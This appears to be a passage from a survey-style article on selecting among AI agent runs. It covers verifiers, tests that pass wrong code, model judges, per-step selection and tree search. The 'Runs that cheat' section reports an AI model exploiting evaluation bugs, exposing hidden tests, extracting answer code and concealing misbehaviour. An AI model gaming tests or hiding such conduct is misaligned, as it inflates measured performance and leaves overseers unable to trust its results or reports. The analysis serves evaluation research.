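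The amount of data used to train a verifier can determine whether sampling more runs helps. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained verifiers on different numbers of labelled runs and used them to select from up to 32 runs per problem. As n rose, verifiers trained on more than 20,000 runs generally improved results, while some trained on fewer than 5,000 made them worse. The paper attributes the decline to unfamiliar runs, which are more likely to appear in a larger pool, where a single wrong run with a very high score is enough to cause a wrong selection. At n = 32, the final verifier raised the share of problems solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for one agent and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one.

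A verifier that improves selection may still be a poor reward for training. Two of Shum and colleagues' early verifiers improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards for reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement and the other to a collapse in training. Training, unlike selection, uses the scores of all the runs.

Specialised verifiers still help newer agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on marked failures in agent runs. Using it to choose from a fixed pool of candidates gave 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Single runs of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.8% and 75.6%. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, to choose from the same pool gave only 84.3% and 75.8%. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is small, perhaps because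 most of the training runs came from command-line work.

The "true" success rate in these experiments is also measured by tests. Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from real GitHub projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported bug.

### Wrong code that passes the tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured what happens when a user keeps sampling until a program passes its tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems, with the limited original tests as the scorer and much larger test suites for the same problems as the true reward. For HumanEval, they drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model.

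Once a program has passed the tests, drawing more samples can't improve it. With unlimited samples, the success rate is therefore the share of passing programs that are correct. That share was lower for weaker models. For some, it was below GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, so no number of samples would let them match that rate.

In a typical false positive, the problem asked for the positive numbers in a list, and the program converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

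The rate of wrong programs returned rose with the number of attempts K, even though the chance that a passing program is wrong stays the same from draw to draw on a given problem. This happens because easy problems drop out after a few attempts, so the extra sampling goes to the hard ones. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 80% of problems are easy, and each attempt on them gives a correct program 60% of the time and a wrong one that passes 1% of the time. On the other 20%, these rates are 0.5% and 5%. A correct program scores 1 point, a wrong program that passes scores −4, and returning nothing scores 0.

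| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 2% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 74% | 4% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 80% | 14% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 81% | 19% | 0.03 |

The number of correct programs never falls as K rises, so a user who ignores the harm from hidden bugs would see only improvement. Stroebl and colleagues found that if a hidden bug does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best K was 5 or less for all four models in their main test, which came from the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama families. When bugs did more harm than that, the best K was sometimes zero, meaning that the user was better off without the model. False positives accumulated at quite different rates across models, and the researchers found no explanation.

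These were short problems, 2024 models and tests written by people. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an earlier study of repeated sampling, likewise warns that software tests can pass incorrect code and fail correct code. Tests written by a model, like those of Jain and colleagues, may also fail every correct patch, a possibility that Stroebl and colleagues' set-up excluded.

### Judges that accept plausible failures

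Many agent tasks have no tests, so a language model has to decide whether a run succeeded. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected stored runs from 14 tasks in areas such as finance, robotics and office work. A judge marked each run as a pass or a fail based on the instructions, the record of the run and the files it produced. The method then returned one of the passing runs at random. A single run succeeded 22.9% of the time.

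| Judge | Success with 10 runs | n with the highest success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.3% | 9 |
| Majority vote of three models | 31.3% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent that can open the files | 33.9% | 5 |
| The same agent with a refined inspection procedure | 45.5% | 10 |

The judges' error rates explain most of this. GPT-5.2 accepted 47% of the successful runs and about 51% of the failed ones, so its verdicts were slightly worse than chance. The agent judge accepted 105 of 156 failed runs without the refined procedure and 71 with it. Han and colleagues developed the procedure by repeatedly revising it based on misjudged runs from other tasks.

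Iyengar's formula gives a ceiling of 32% when applied to the best judge's overall error rates, well below the measured 45.5%. The formula treats all tasks alike. If a judge separates good runs from bad ones on some tasks but accepts nearly everything on others, the average over tasks can be much higher than the formula predicts from overall error rates.

With only fourteen tasks, one task changing from always failing to always succeeding would raise the average by 7.1 points, which equals the best judge's lead over the strongest competing method. Both that lead and the peaks at five runs may be due to chance.

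A judge that can open files also benefits from a fixed protocol for checking them. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a verifier that followed such a protocol to check an agent's claims against files and other evidence improved on the average single run by 4.4 points with one model and 4.1 with another. A verifier with the same access but no protocol achieved about half of that gain, and majority voting added little. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also finds that the remaining room for improvement is in selection, since repeated attempts produce successes faster than current selectors can find them.

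### Runs that cheat

A run can also pass because the agent cheated, which METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR found cheating in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

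| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but their range shows how much a scorer that counts cheating as success can overstate performance. The effect must be largest on long tasks, where honest successes are rare.

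METR did not select among runs, so the effect of selection here is an inference. Suppose that on a long task an agent succeeds honestly in 5% of runs, passes the tests by cheating in another 5%, and fails the tests in the rest. A user who accepts a single run if it passes gets a cheating run 5% of the time, but one who samples 20 runs and returns a random passing run gets a cheating run 44% of the time. On an easy task with 80% honest successes and the same 5% cheating rate, sampling 20 runs this way would return a cheating run only about 6% of the time.

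A judge that reads the whole run might notice the exploit, while a test suite can't. But METR also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and Jain and colleagues' verifier gave weight to the agent's own account of its work. A cheating run with a confident summary could therefore score well with both the judge and the test suite.

### Choosing one command at a time

Whole-run selection becomes inefficient as tasks get longer, as best-of-n does on long replies. If every command has an independent 2% chance of ruining the task, a run of 100 commands succeeds 13% of the time, and at least one of ten runs succeeds 76% of the time. With 300 commands, at least one of ten runs succeeds only 2% of the time. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, so the decline should be slower, but it is still a reason to select before the run ends.

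WebDreamer, the planner in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), applies model predictive control to web browsing:

1. Ask the language model for several candidate actions on the current page, such as clicking a link or typing in a search box.
2. For each one, have a model describe in words how the page would change, imagine a plausible next action, and describe its effect too.
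3. Have a model score each imagined two-step sequence.
4. Execute the first action of the best sequence, read the real page, and repeat.

The agent does not execute the rejected actions on the website, so the method needs no copy of the site. It relies on the model's predictions, which can be far from reliable, as Predictive-Decoding's results on simulated household tasks showed. Reading the real page after each action lets the agent recover from a wrong prediction, unless the action has already done damage.

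Other systems judge the candidate actions without simulating their effects. One is GTA1, which chooses among several proposed actions at each step of a task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that GTA1 with GPT-5 reached 63.4% on OSWorld, compared with 62.6% for an average single run of their own agent and 69.9% for the best of ten runs. The agents differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the selection method. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that choosing one action at a time commits the agent to its current plan, even when a different route would be easier.

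*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports results for a coding agent with different numbers of candidate actions per step. Without selection, the agent solved 75.5% of its tasks in an average of 46.4 steps. Choosing among three candidates at every step gave 76.2%, and choosing among five gave 76.0%. These gains are small enough to be due to chance. With five candidates, the average run fell to 35.9 steps, but the total cost was 2.32 times the baseline because every step required extra generation and scoring.

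The pressure on the scorer is much higher than these small gains suggest. The environment responds to a command the same way whether or not the agent used selection, so only the choices contribute to the KL divergence, and their contributions add up as they do for text. Thirty-six choices among five candidates each can produce a divergence of up to 29 nats, compared with at most 2.3 for one choice among 26 runs. The actual divergence is probably well below 29, because coding agents often propose the same command several times.

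When the prompt told the agent to propose varied alternatives for a verifier to choose from, success fell to 70.2% with three candidates and 69.2% with five, although the runs were shorter. *SWE-VERIFIER* attributes the loss to disruption of the agent's usual exploration. The request for variety changed the base policy, and selection didn't make up for the weaker proposals.

### Going back and trying another branch

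With tree search, an agent tries actions instead of predicting their results. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) has a web agent execute an action, look at the resulting page, and return to an earlier page if another branch looks more promising. The method assumes deterministic transitions, meaning the same action on the same page always has the same result. Otherwise, going back and repeating an action might lead somewhere new.

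*Agent Alpha* (2026) uses a tree search for desktop tasks and chooses which branch to extend with a rule called UCT. In its standard form, the rule picks the branch with the largest value of

average score + c · √(log N / Nᵢ),

where N is the number of visits to the current state, Nᵢ is the number of visits to branch i, and c sets the strength of exploration. Suppose c = 1 and the search has visited one branch eight times with an average score of 0.6 and another twice with an average of 0.5. Their values are 1.14 and 1.57, so the search tries the second branch again despite its lower average. *Agent Alpha* criticises whole-run selection because parallel runs learn nothing from one another. If the first three runs all fail at the same dialog box, the fourth may do so too, while a tree search can lower the score of that branch.

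The search visits real pages, so it makes no prediction errors, but it still needs a scorer for unfinished work. As with partial maths solutions, if the scorer overrates a state, the search can abandon a branch that would have succeeded.

Backtracking takes little work if the system can save and restore its state. Otherwise the search has to restart and repeat the earlier commands. Exploring 20 states that each lie ten commands deep then takes 200 commands, as many as 20 separate ten-command runs.

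Some actions can't be undone. If a search sends an email, pays an invoice or deletes a shared file, abandoning that branch doesn't reverse the action. Whole-run selection has the same problem with anything outside the copied machine. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues mention that parallel runs can interfere with one another through email, cloud storage and shopping carts, and ten agents booking the same hotel could leave ten bookings. The user could give the agents a simulated booking site and repeat the chosen run on the real one, but repeating a fixed list of commands is open loop, so it fails if the room has been taken in the meantime.

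### Measurements that are missing

None of these agent studies plots true success against n for tasks of increasing length, using a scorer with a known, fixed error. Khattar and colleagues ran a similar test for robots, adding chosen errors to a simulator and rescoring every selected action without them. The same kind of experiment with coding agents could start with an accurate test suite, remove a fixed share of its tests, select patches with the remaining tests, and check the selected patches with the full suite. Running it on tasks of 20, 100 and 500 commands would show whether the best n falls as tasks get longer.

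The studies also don't compare whole-run selection, per-step selection and tree search with the same agent, scorer and computing budget. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues come closest to accounting fairly for the computation that whole-run selection uses. A single agent did best when the total number of steps was small, because dividing the steps among several agents left each with too few to finish. Four runs sharing 200 steps scored 4.25 points higher than one run with 100 steps.

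It is also unknown how often selection returns a cheating run as n grows, or how many unwanted side effects rejected runs leave behind. Even ordinary success curves are hard to interpret at current benchmark sizes. At a success rate of around 67%, detecting a 2-point difference between two values of n with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level requires about 8,700 tasks for each value if the two tests use different tasks. Using the same tasks for both reduces the number, but OSWorld has only 361 tasks and SWE-bench Verified has 500.
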